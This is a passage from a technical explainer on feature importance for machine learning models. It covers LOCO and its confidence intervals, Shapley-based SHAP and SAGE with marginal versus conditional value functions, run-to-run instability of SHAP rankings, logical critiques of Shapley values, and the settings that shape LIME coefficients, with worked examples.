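LOCO needs one model with all the features and another for each deleted feature, so 100 features require 101 models. Five-fold cross-validation raises the number to 505, and repeating every fit ten times raises it to 5,050. Burk and colleagues recommend repeating fits for learners that use random numbers. If two runs with the same features differ in loss by 0.02, a single comparison can't reliably detect an importance of 0.01.

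Conditional importance also takes extra computation, because its sampler often needs a separate regression for each feature. LOCO therefore takes the most computation relative to conditional importance when the outcome needs a large model but the features are easy to predict from one another.

### Intervals for two fitted models

Lei and colleagues train both models on half of the data. For every row in the other half, they compute the difference between the two absolute errors:

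Δj = |Y − f−j(X−j)| − |Y − f(X)|

The average of these differences estimates the importance, and their standard deviation gives an approximate confidence interval. A sign or Wilcoxon test can assess the median instead, which is safer when a few rows have very large errors. Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of features tested.

They illustrated the method with 200 rows and 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. On half of the rows, they trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It selected 17 features, including the five relevant ones. They then retrained without each selected feature in turn. On the other half of the rows, the intervals for the relevant features were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were close to zero.

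The same paper offers a local version, which computes Δj for every outcome in a range of plausible outcomes for one case. If the range is centred on f(x), these values are all positive only when the predictions with and without the feature differ by more than the full width of the range. With standard Gaussian noise, a 90% range is about 3.3 wide even for a perfect model. The local version can therefore miss features that clearly affect the average loss.

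These intervals are conditional on the first half of the data, so they describe only the two models trained on it. They don't cover the importance that different training rows would have given, or the importance in the population.

### Intervals for the population

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance as how much worse the best possible predictor performs when it can't use that feature. Performance can mean R², accuracy, deviance (a measure based on cross-entropy) or AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper applies this definition to study which features of HIV-1 proteins predict resistance to an antibody, regardless of the algorithm used.

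Flexible learners make errors that shrink slowly as the sample grows, which would normally bias an estimate of a population quantity. LOCO is less sensitive to these errors because the best predictor minimizes the expected loss, so small departures from it raise the loss very little. If a model's predictions differ from the best predictor's by 0.1, its expected squared error rises by only 0.01. Williamson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the simple difference in performance with and without the feature is as precise as any estimator can be in large samples.

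This protection comes from comparing losses. Averaging the squared difference between the two models' predictions estimates the same quantity, but errors in the models affect that average more directly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that this average needs a correction to reach the same precision.

Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting. The analyst divides the data into blocks, trains both models on all blocks but one, and computes their losses on the remaining block. The analyst repeats this until each block has been the test data once, then averages the results. This uses every row in the estimate without testing any model on its own training rows.

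### Why zero importance is a problem

The usual confidence interval for the population value fails when the true importance is zero, which is often the case researchers most want to test. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, explain the problem with a simpler quantity, the square of a mean. Suppose an analyst estimates μ² by squaring the average of 100 observations with variance 1. If μ = 1, the estimate is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If μ = 0, the estimate cannot fall below the true value, and its distribution is skewed, with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. When μ is near zero, the distribution is between these two.

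LOCO under squared error behaves like conditional importance because it is also an average square. If a feature adds nothing, the best predictors with and without it are the same function. As the fitted models approach that function, the differences in their losses, and the variance of those differences, shrink towards zero, so the normal approximation fails.

Two fitted models usually differ a little even when the feature is useless, and their difference in loss then results from how training went. Lei and colleagues' interval can still be valid for its own target, but a significant difference between the models does not prove that the feature carries information in the population.

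Williamson and colleagues solve the problem by estimating the performance of the full and reduced models on separate halves of the data. The random errors in the two losses no longer cancel, so the difference keeps a positive variance but is much less precise. In Example B with σ² = 1 and 1,000 rows, the standard error for X2 would be about 0.09 even with perfect models. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need an estimated importance of at least 0.15, so it would usually miss a true importance of 0.1. In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the loss of power as substantial.

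Williamson and colleagues also offer a test of whether importance exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. The test is useful in very large samples, where a trivial importance can be statistically significant.

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep all the data together and widen the interval by s/√n on each side, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the same example, this adds about 0.045 to each side. The method is simple, but s is in the outcome's units and LOCO under squared error is in squared units, so measuring a hospital stay in hours instead of days changes the size of the widening relative to the LOCO estimate. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is valid for every value of the importance and shrinks at the fastest possible rate when the importance is zero.

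Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe an interval that needs no standard error. For 90% coverage, the analyst divides the data into five blocks, estimates importance separately in each, and reports the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, this range misses the true importance only 6.25% of the time, when all five estimates are too high or all five are too low. The drawback is that each estimate uses only a fifth of the data. They widen this interval too, in case the true importance is zero.

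### The case against Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that LOCO provides most of what Shapley values provide with much less computation. When value is measured by squared error, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO values in models with different sets of the other features. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features requires 1,024 models, one for each subset of features, while LOCO requires 11. Sampling the subsets reduces the computation, but accurate inference needs a number of subsets proportional to the number of rows, which can mean fitting thousands of models.

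Verdinelli and Wasserman also find LOCO easier to interpret than Shapley values. A LOCO value of 7.2 means that the expected loss rises by 7.2 without the feature, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 is an average over many models that no one intends to use. Many of those models predict poorly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a feature's importance should depend on them.

Shapley values don't remove the effect of correlation either. Suppose that X1 to X10 are identical features with variance 1, and Y is the sum of X2 to X10 plus noise. LOCO gives X1 an importance of zero. The predictable part of Y has variance 81, which the Shapley value divides equally among the ten features, so X1 gets 8.1 even though the formula for Y doesn't contain it. Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula gives X1 a Shapley value of 100, which can't be right because the ten values must add up to 81.

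LOCO also gives zero to the nine features that do appear in the formula, so this example doesn't clearly favour it. Nor can LOCO show that any of the ten would be an excellent predictor alone. Verdinelli and Wasserman's argument is convincing for an analyst who wants to know what each feature adds to the rest, but an analyst who wants to divide credit for shared information needs more than LOCO.

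### Correcting for correlated features

To correct for correlation, Verdinelli and Wasserman divide LOCO by the variance of the feature that the others leave unexplained:

normalised LOCO(j) = E[(m(X) − m−j(X−j))²] / E[(Xj − E[Xj | X−j])²]

Normalised LOCO restores a value of 1 for X1 in Example B, but it can overcorrect when the outcome is nonlinear. If the outcome in Example B were X1² + ε, ordinary LOCO would be 1.74 at a correlation of 0.6 and normalised LOCO would be 2.72. Both would be 2 if the features were independent.

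Their decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have in an imaginary population where the feature is independent of the others. In the nonlinear example it equals 2 however correlated the features are, but estimating it relies on extrapolation.

Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the measures in four simulated settings with 1,000 rows, averaging over 100 repetitions. Correlation usually affected the Shapley value most, normalised LOCO less, and decorrelated LOCO least. In the fourth setting, however, the decorrelated LOCO estimate was far too low. One feature in that setting was almost exactly three times the square of the feature of interest, so large regions of the input space contained no data.

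In their earlier paper, they try to avoid extrapolation by assuming more about the outcome. If the feature's effect is linear, the analyst can predict both Y and Xj from the other features, then regress the residuals of Y on the residuals of Xj. The slope estimates the feature's coefficient. In Example B, the residuals are Y − 0.6 · X2 and X1 − 0.6 · X2, and the slope is 1. The linearity assumption replaces the missing data, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

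Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, propose transforming the features to make them independent and measuring importance on the new scale. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this can inflate the importance of irrelevant features and cause many false discoveries.

Their more general objection is that an analyst may want shared information to count for less. This applies to the hospital manager deciding whether to pay for a laboratory test. If the other tests predict its result almost perfectly, the hospital loses little by dropping it, but dividing by the unexplained variance would make the test look worth buying. The division also multiplies any error in the LOCO estimate, by about 50 at a correlation of 0.99 in Example B, and with exact copies the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

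Deleting correlated features together avoids this division. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, adding the feature most correlated with it, and recomputing LOCO as the group grows. In Example B, LOCO is 0.64 for X1 alone and 1 for both features together. The value for both includes the 0.36 that they share.

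## Sharing credit among features: SHAP and SAGE

In Example B, LOCO leaves 0.36 of the predictive information unassigned because X1 and X2 share it, whereas Shapley values assign all of it. They come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The rule gives each member the average of what they add over every order in which the group could assemble. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the members, and the analyst has to decide how to score a set of features when the others are missing. Most disagreements about Shapley values concern that decision.

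### From a value function to a Shapley value

A value function v assigns a number to every subset S of the features. To explain one prediction f(x), let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the average output when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are.

In Example A at the input (1, 1), the average output is 0.25. Learning that either coin shows 1 raises the expected output to 0.5, and learning both raises it to 1. There are two orders in which to learn the coins:

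| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For p features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

φj = ΣS [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

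Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

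Because of efficiency, the values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output. At (1, 1), the two values of 0.375 account for the rise from the average of 0.25 to the output of 1. At (1, 0), x1 receives 0.125 and x2 receives −0.375, which together account for the drop from 0.25 to 0.

Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when features interact. In Example A, the output of 1 requires both coins. Giving each coin half of the credit is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the function that either coin produced half of the output.

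### Dividing a prediction or dividing performance

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a prediction, as in the calculation above. SAGE applies it to performance. Its value function is the reduction in expected loss compared with always predicting the average output:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f∅)] − E[L(Y, fS(XS))]

Here fS is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and f∅ is its overall average. In Example A, always predicting 0.25 gives a squared error of 0.1875. Knowing one coin lowers the error to 0.125, and knowing both lowers it to 0. Each coin therefore has a SAGE value of 0.09375, half of the total reduction.

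Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value is also an average of SHAP-style values computed for each row's loss instead of its prediction. With the best possible model and cross-entropy loss, a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information about Y that the feature adds to different subsets of the other features. In Example A, this is about 0.41 bits per coin. SAGE values also don't depend on a feature's units. For example, replacing gene counts with their logarithms doesn't change the SAGE values if the model converts the logarithms back to counts.

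To rank features globally, analysts average the absolute SHAP values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. For the four inputs in Example A, the SHAP values of x1 are 0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.125. These values average 0, but their absolute values average 0.25.

This average measures how much of the model's typical departure from its mean output the rule assigns to the feature, not whether the feature improves the predictions. In the earlier case of f(x1) = x1 with an unrelated outcome, a standard Gaussian X1 has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.80 but a SAGE value of −1. Covert and colleagues report that SAGE can help identify corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly. Mean absolute SHAP is less suited to this, since a corrupted feature can change predictions as much as an uncorrupted one.

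### What replaces the absent features

Both methods need the model's expected output when some features are unknown. Researchers use two definitions:

- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(xS, X−S)]. The absent features take their values from random rows of a background data set, whether or not those values fit the known ones.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. The absent features take values that fit the known ones.

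Some papers call marginal SHAP "interventional" and conditional SHAP "observational". "Marginal" here describes the replacement values, so marginal SHAP differs from the marginal importance of a feature used alone.

The two definitions agree in Example A because the coins are independent. In Example B, where f(x) = x1, they differ for one subset:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
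|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.6 · x2 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x1 |

Marginal SHAP therefore gives x1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Conditional SHAP gives them x1 − 0.3 · x2 and 0.3 · x2, so a feature that the model does not use receives credit. At the input (0.5, 2), the conditional values are −0.1 and 0.6. The SHAP value for X1 is negative even though x1 is above average, because x1 is lower than its expected value given x2 = 2, which is about 1.2.

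The choice carries over to the global measures in Example B:

| Global measure | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Conditional SHAP satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the model. X2 is not a dummy in that sense, because knowing x2 changes the expected output when x1 is unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter axiom by Sundararajan and Najmi that requires a feature to receive zero attribution if changing its value never changes the model's output. Marginal SHAP satisfies this stricter axiom, but conditional SHAP does not.

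The conditional rows of the table show why SAGE gave credit to the irrelevant feature in the earlier simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. The researchers trained gradient boosting on 10,000 observations in each of 100 repetitions, so a small sample does not explain the result.

They also prove that marginal SAGE gives zero importance to a feature that adds no information beyond the other features, for the best possible model and under the same noise assumptions as before. In data on bicycle rentals, conditional SAGE gave importance to the year, while the measures that satisfy their minimal axiom did not. Because they could not be certain that the year was irrelevant, they repeated the test with an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect, and got the same result.

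### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose again that X2 is a copy of X1. The models x1, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 and 3x1 − 2x2 then give the same prediction for every row that can occur. Marginal SHAP credits the columns the formula uses, so it gives X1 and X2 the values x1 and 0 in the first model, 0.5x1 and 0.5x2 in the second, and 3x1 and −2x2 in the third. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.5x1 in all three models because it credits columns for the information they carry.

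Chen and colleagues call these aims being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application. Researchers have not always distinguished between them. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but suggested computing it with the marginal version. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, observe that the marginal version has since become dominant, both in the most widely used software and in later work by Lundberg and Lee.

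Chen and colleagues support marginal SHAP with a loan example. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, then ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP. Replacing up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values lowered the predicted log odds of default much more under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one.

The algebra nearly guarantees this result. For a linear score with coefficients βj, the marginal SHAP value is βj(xj − μj), where μj is the feature's average. The score falls by exactly this amount when feature j moves to its average, so the test favors marginal SHAP, which computes the same quantity. That quantity is still the relevant one for an applicant who can change one entry on the form and leave the rest alone.

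In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) defends the marginal version on causal grounds. He argues that the marginal and conditional versions disagree because each makes implicit assumptions in place of missing causal information, and he concludes that the conditional approach is unsound. Other supporters of the marginal version interpret it as an intervention that sets some features to chosen values.

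The intervention acts on the model's inputs. Typing a different number into the field for X2 doesn't alter the number in the field for X1, however strongly the features are correlated. Marginal SHAP therefore doesn't measure the effect of changing X2 in the world. If X2 causes X1, changing X2 would also change X1 and so the prediction, even though the marginal SHAP value of X2 is zero.

The first argument for the conditional version is that the marginal version evaluates the model on rows where it has to extrapolate, as permutation importance does. According to *shapr*, this is partly why marginal values can be misleading when features are highly dependent.

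Chen and colleagues also consider a case in which the model itself is of little interest. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso on these data and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and conditional values give some of the credit to the dropped genes.

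They also show that marginal values reflect the correlation too when the model is an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to share weight among correlated features. A biologist can therefore get the same benefit by choosing a model that suits the question instead of changing the explanation method.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit as well. They suggest that such values could expose a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for it.

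Adding body mass index also lowered the importance of the other features, although the model stayed the same. In Example B, X1 receives x1 if it is the only feature listed and x1 − 0.3 · x2 if X2 is also listed. Readers can't interpret conditional values without knowing which features the analyst included.

### A zero average for a feature the model uses

Marginal SHAP satisfies the stricter dummy axiom, so a feature that the model ignores always receives zero. But the model can still depend on a feature that always receives zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature over a ring-shaped set of inputs, even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring.

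A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose that only four rows occur, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with equal probability, and that the model is f(x) = x1(1 − 4x2²). On all four rows, the output equals x1. At (1, 0), the marginal value function gives:

- 0 when nothing is known;
- −1 when only x1 is known, because half of the background rows have x2 = 0 and lead to an output of 1, while the other half lead to −3;
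- 0 when only x2 is known;
- 1 when both are known.

Feature x1 adds −1 if it comes first and +1 if it comes last, so its SHAP value is 0 and x2 gets all the credit. The same happens at (−1, 0), and both features have SHAP values of 0 at the other two rows. The mean absolute SHAP value of X1 is therefore zero, although the output equals x1 on every real row. An analyst who dropped X1 could no longer distinguish the first two rows. The output of −3 comes from rows such as (1, 1), which never occur. Conditional SHAP doesn't use those rows, and here it gives x1 all the credit.

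Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a simple correction for marginal SHAP. The analyst shuffles every column of the data independently, computes SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their absolute values for each feature. In the small case, this raises the average for X1 from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average over the shuffled table is small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, even if its values are far from the exact SHAP values.

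A small average on shuffled data is a good reason to discard a feature, but a large one does not show that the feature is needed, because it may come entirely from rows that do not occur in the real data. For example, if the model is 3x1 − 2x2 and the two columns are identical standard Gaussians, the shuffled average for X2 is about 1.6, yet an analyst could drop X2 and reproduce every real prediction from x1.

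### Estimating the values by sampling

Exact calculation is rarely practical with many features, so SAGE samples orders instead:

1. Draw a row of data and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the average output and reveal the row's features one at a time in that order.
3. At each step, fill in the hidden features several times, average the model's outputs and compute the loss.
4. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it is revealed.
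5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits.

Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. The algorithm can therefore estimate its standard errors and stop when the largest is, for example, below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest SAGE values. These standard errors measure only the error from the algorithm's sampling for one fitted model. The convergence proof assumes that the hidden values come from the correct conditional distribution. In practice, the algorithm draws them from the marginal distribution, which is easier but brings the results closer to marginal SAGE.

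KernelSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted regression. They are the numbers φ1, …, φp whose sums over subsets best match the value function, measured from its value for the empty set, when a subset S has the weight:

(p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|)]

Here C(p, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. KernelSHAP computes the value function for a sample of subsets and solves the regression, forcing the SHAP values to add up to f(x) minus the average output.

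SHAP values can be computed faster for some types of model. For linear models with Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues separate the sum over feature subsets from the input, so the analyst computes this slow sum once and then explains any row with a few matrix multiplications. They also found that sampled estimates of conditional SHAP values converge more slowly as correlation between features rises.

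For tree ensembles, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) points out that a feature gets no marginal credit from a tree that never splits on it. The number of subsets to consider therefore depends on the features in each tree, not the total number of features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for these models, computes neither the marginal nor the conditional values, and its results can differ between ensembles that compute the same function with differently structured trees.

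### Rankings that change between runs

Software for marginal SHAP usually draws the hidden features from a small background sample, often of 100 rows. A different sample gives different values for the same model and input. Consider f(x) = x1 + x2 with independent standard Gaussian features, at the input (1, 0.95). The exact SHAP values are 1 and 0.95, so x1 should rank first. With 100 background rows, each value shifts by its feature's sample mean, and x2 ranks first in about 36% of runs. With 1,600 rows, x2 still ranks first in about 8% of runs.

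In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real data. They used four data sets on income, credit and diabetes, and five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They explained each test case five times with 100 background rows and compared every pair of runs. They judged whether two rankings differed substantially using a threshold from a simulation that randomly perturbs a shared ranking.

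The feature rankings were unstable, even though the straight-line distance between two sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded its own threshold. For FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows, the sets of top three features differed by more than their threshold in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the data set. The highest figure came from Give Me Some Credit, a data set of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, where two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. In the German Credit and diabetes data, the same feature ranked first in about 96% or more of runs.

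Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to features with similar SHAP values, which a small change can reorder. In the borrower data, some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Choosing the background rows more carefully helped only partly. A method that compresses the data into a representative sample reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the background data with cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but the centres form a different population and so define different SHAP values, which are wrong if the analyst wants values for the original data. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features found with cluster centres differed substantially from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

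The researchers also held the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on the smaller data sets, and less on the larger ones. The comparison is imperfect because they could not fully control KernelSHAP's random choice of subsets. Still, it suggests that a larger background sample is the better use of effort for a large data set, and that with a few hundred rows the model itself may be the main source of instability.

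Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of results over several runs instead of a single ranking. This can take a lot of computing time. One configuration, with 9,000 test cases from the borrower data, took about 24 hours per run on one graphics processor, so five runs took about five days.

### Confidence intervals for average SHAP values

Repeated runs on one model can't show how far its average SHAP values are from the population values. Whitehouse and colleagues define the population values using the marginal value function, with the fitted model replaced by m(x), the best prediction of Y under squared error. They construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP value. Williamson and Feng had earlier given intervals for Shapley shares of performance measures such as R² and accuracy, but not for these averages.

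The obvious estimate, the average of a fitted model's SHAP values, is too sensitive to errors in the model. If the fitted model in Example B is 1.1 · x1 instead of x1, the expected squared error rises by only 0.01, but the mean absolute SHAP value of X1 rises by 10%, from 0.80 to 0.88. With flexible learners, an ordinary confidence interval would therefore be centred on the wrong value.

Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms to the estimate, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the estimated m. They prove that the corrected estimate of the mean squared value is approximately normal in large samples. The usual theory does not apply to the mean absolute value because the absolute value function has a corner at zero. They therefore replace the corner with a smooth curve that becomes sharper as the sample grows, at a rate that keeps the interval valid.

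Their guarantee requires that the density of the shuffled rows, divided by that of the real rows, not vary too much. This ratio is infinite for impossible rows, so the guarantee excludes data in which one feature is a function of another. For two Gaussian features, the variance of the ratio is already infinite at a correlation of 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover Example B either.

As with LOCO, the normal approximation fails when the true importance is zero, so the method is better suited to measuring how important a relevant feature is than to testing whether a feature matters.

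### Credit for logically irrelevant features

Another criticism applies even to exact Shapley values with independent features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logical definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed.

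At (1, 0) in Example A, x2 = 0 alone guarantees the output of 0. The only abductive explanation is {x2}, so x1 is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 0.125. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three binary features, where the model outputs x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 together guarantee it. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values of x1, x2 and x3 are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. So x3 receives credit even though the model does not use it when x1 = 1.

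This differs from the credit that conditional SHAP gives to X2 in Example B, because the model here does use x3 for other inputs. The value of 0.125 is correct by its own definition, since learning that x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely when x1 is unknown. That information may help explain how the output departs from its average, but it doesn't help identify what would guarantee this prediction.

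The harder cases are those where the order of importance is wrong. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of binary features from four upwards, some function and input give an irrelevant feature a larger Shapley value, in absolute size, than a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show something similar with a regression tree on only two binary features:

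| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, whatever the value of x2. Yet the SHAP value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 0.25. Learning x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning x1 after x2 lowers it from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so the SHAP value of 0 does not mean that x1 had no influence.

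Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the value function causes the problem, not Shapley's rule. Their main correction sets v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and v(S) = 0 otherwise. For a regression model, the analyst chooses how large a change in output counts as a different prediction. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

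| Case | SHAP values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example A at (1, 1) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Example A at (1, 0) | 0.125, −0.375 | 0, 1 |
| Three binary features at (1, 0, 1) | −0.25, −0.375, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Regression tree at (1, 1) | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |

Corrected scores can be much harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuits, fast algorithms exist for the usual SHAP values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is known. Both are easy to compute for a model small enough to write out as a table.

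They therefore also offer sSHAP, a version that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a new function that equals 1 when the prediction matches the one to explain and 0 when it doesn't. They compared it with ordinary SHAP on 112 inputs across six decision trees that earlier work had identified as problematic. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and sSHAP never did. Because they chose trees with known problems, the 43 cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are in practice.

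The version that needs less computation also lacks the guarantee. In Example A at (1, 0), the new function is 1 − f, so sSHAP only reverses the signs of the SHAP values, and the irrelevant x1 still has an absolute score of 0.125. Both versions ignore how far the output moves. For example, a feature that raises a patient's estimated risk from 51% to 99% gets no credit for the increase if the predicted class is the same at both values.

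## Fitting a linear model around one prediction: LIME

SHAP divides one prediction among the features. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead describes how the model's output changes around one input. It fits a linear model that imitates the original model near that input and uses the coefficients as importances. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the method, which has five steps:

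1. Create altered copies of the input, such as a patient's record with some values changed.
2. Record the model's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a simple linear model g to these outputs, using the weights.
5. Report the coefficients of g.

In symbols, g minimises:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The linear model uses z′, a vector of zeros and ones that describes the copy in simplified form. For a text, each entry of z′ shows whether the copy keeps a particular word.

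Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any document, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. They also trained a faulty classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. After 27 graduate students saw LIME's explanations, the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. LIME can therefore reveal which features a model uses, but the size of its coefficients depends on several settings, especially for numerical data.

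### The settings behind a coefficient

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the public software for tabular data. The table lists its main settings.

| Setting | Usual choice | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output to explain | Probability of one class | Whether coefficients describe scores or labels |
| Sampling distribution | Each feature drawn independently | Which combinations of values g has to imitate |
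| Discretisation | Four bins per feature, split at the quartiles | Whether a coefficient is a slope or the effect of being in a bin |
| Kernel width | Proportional to the square root of the number of features | How much distant copies count |
| Penalty | Ridge, which penalises squared coefficients | How far coefficients shrink towards zero |

Ribeiro and colleagues used a different penalty, which limits g to a chosen number of features. Sampling each feature independently creates the same kind of unrealistic rows as shuffling. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour on such rows may not match its behaviour on real data.

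With bins, each feature of a copy that falls outside the input's bin multiplies the copy's weight by a = exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width for d features as √(0.75d), while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives 0.75√d. A copy that falls outside the input's bin for every feature keeps 51% of the full weight under the first formula and 41% under the second, so the default fit is much less local than the method's name suggests.

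### One model, different coefficients

In Example A, suppose that the copies take the four combinations of the coins equally often. The coefficient of x1 is then a weighted average of two effects on the output:

β1 = (effect of x1 when x2 is unchanged + a · effect of x1 when x2 has changed) / (1 + a)

At (1, 1), keeping x1 at 1 instead of changing it to 0 raises the output by 1 if x2 is still 1, and has no effect otherwise. The coefficient of x1 is therefore 1/(1 + a), and by symmetry x2 has the same coefficient. The table also gives the coefficients at two other inputs. A negative coefficient means that keeping the feature's current value lowers the output.

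| a | x1 and x2 at (1, 1) | x1 at (1, 0) | x2 at (1, 0) | x1 and x2 at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, so LIME coefficients depend on the neighbourhood as well as the model. With equal weights, LIME fits the same line, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25, at every input. In a very narrow neighbourhood, each coefficient measures only the effect of changing that one feature. At (0, 0), changing either coin alone has no effect, although changing both would change the output.

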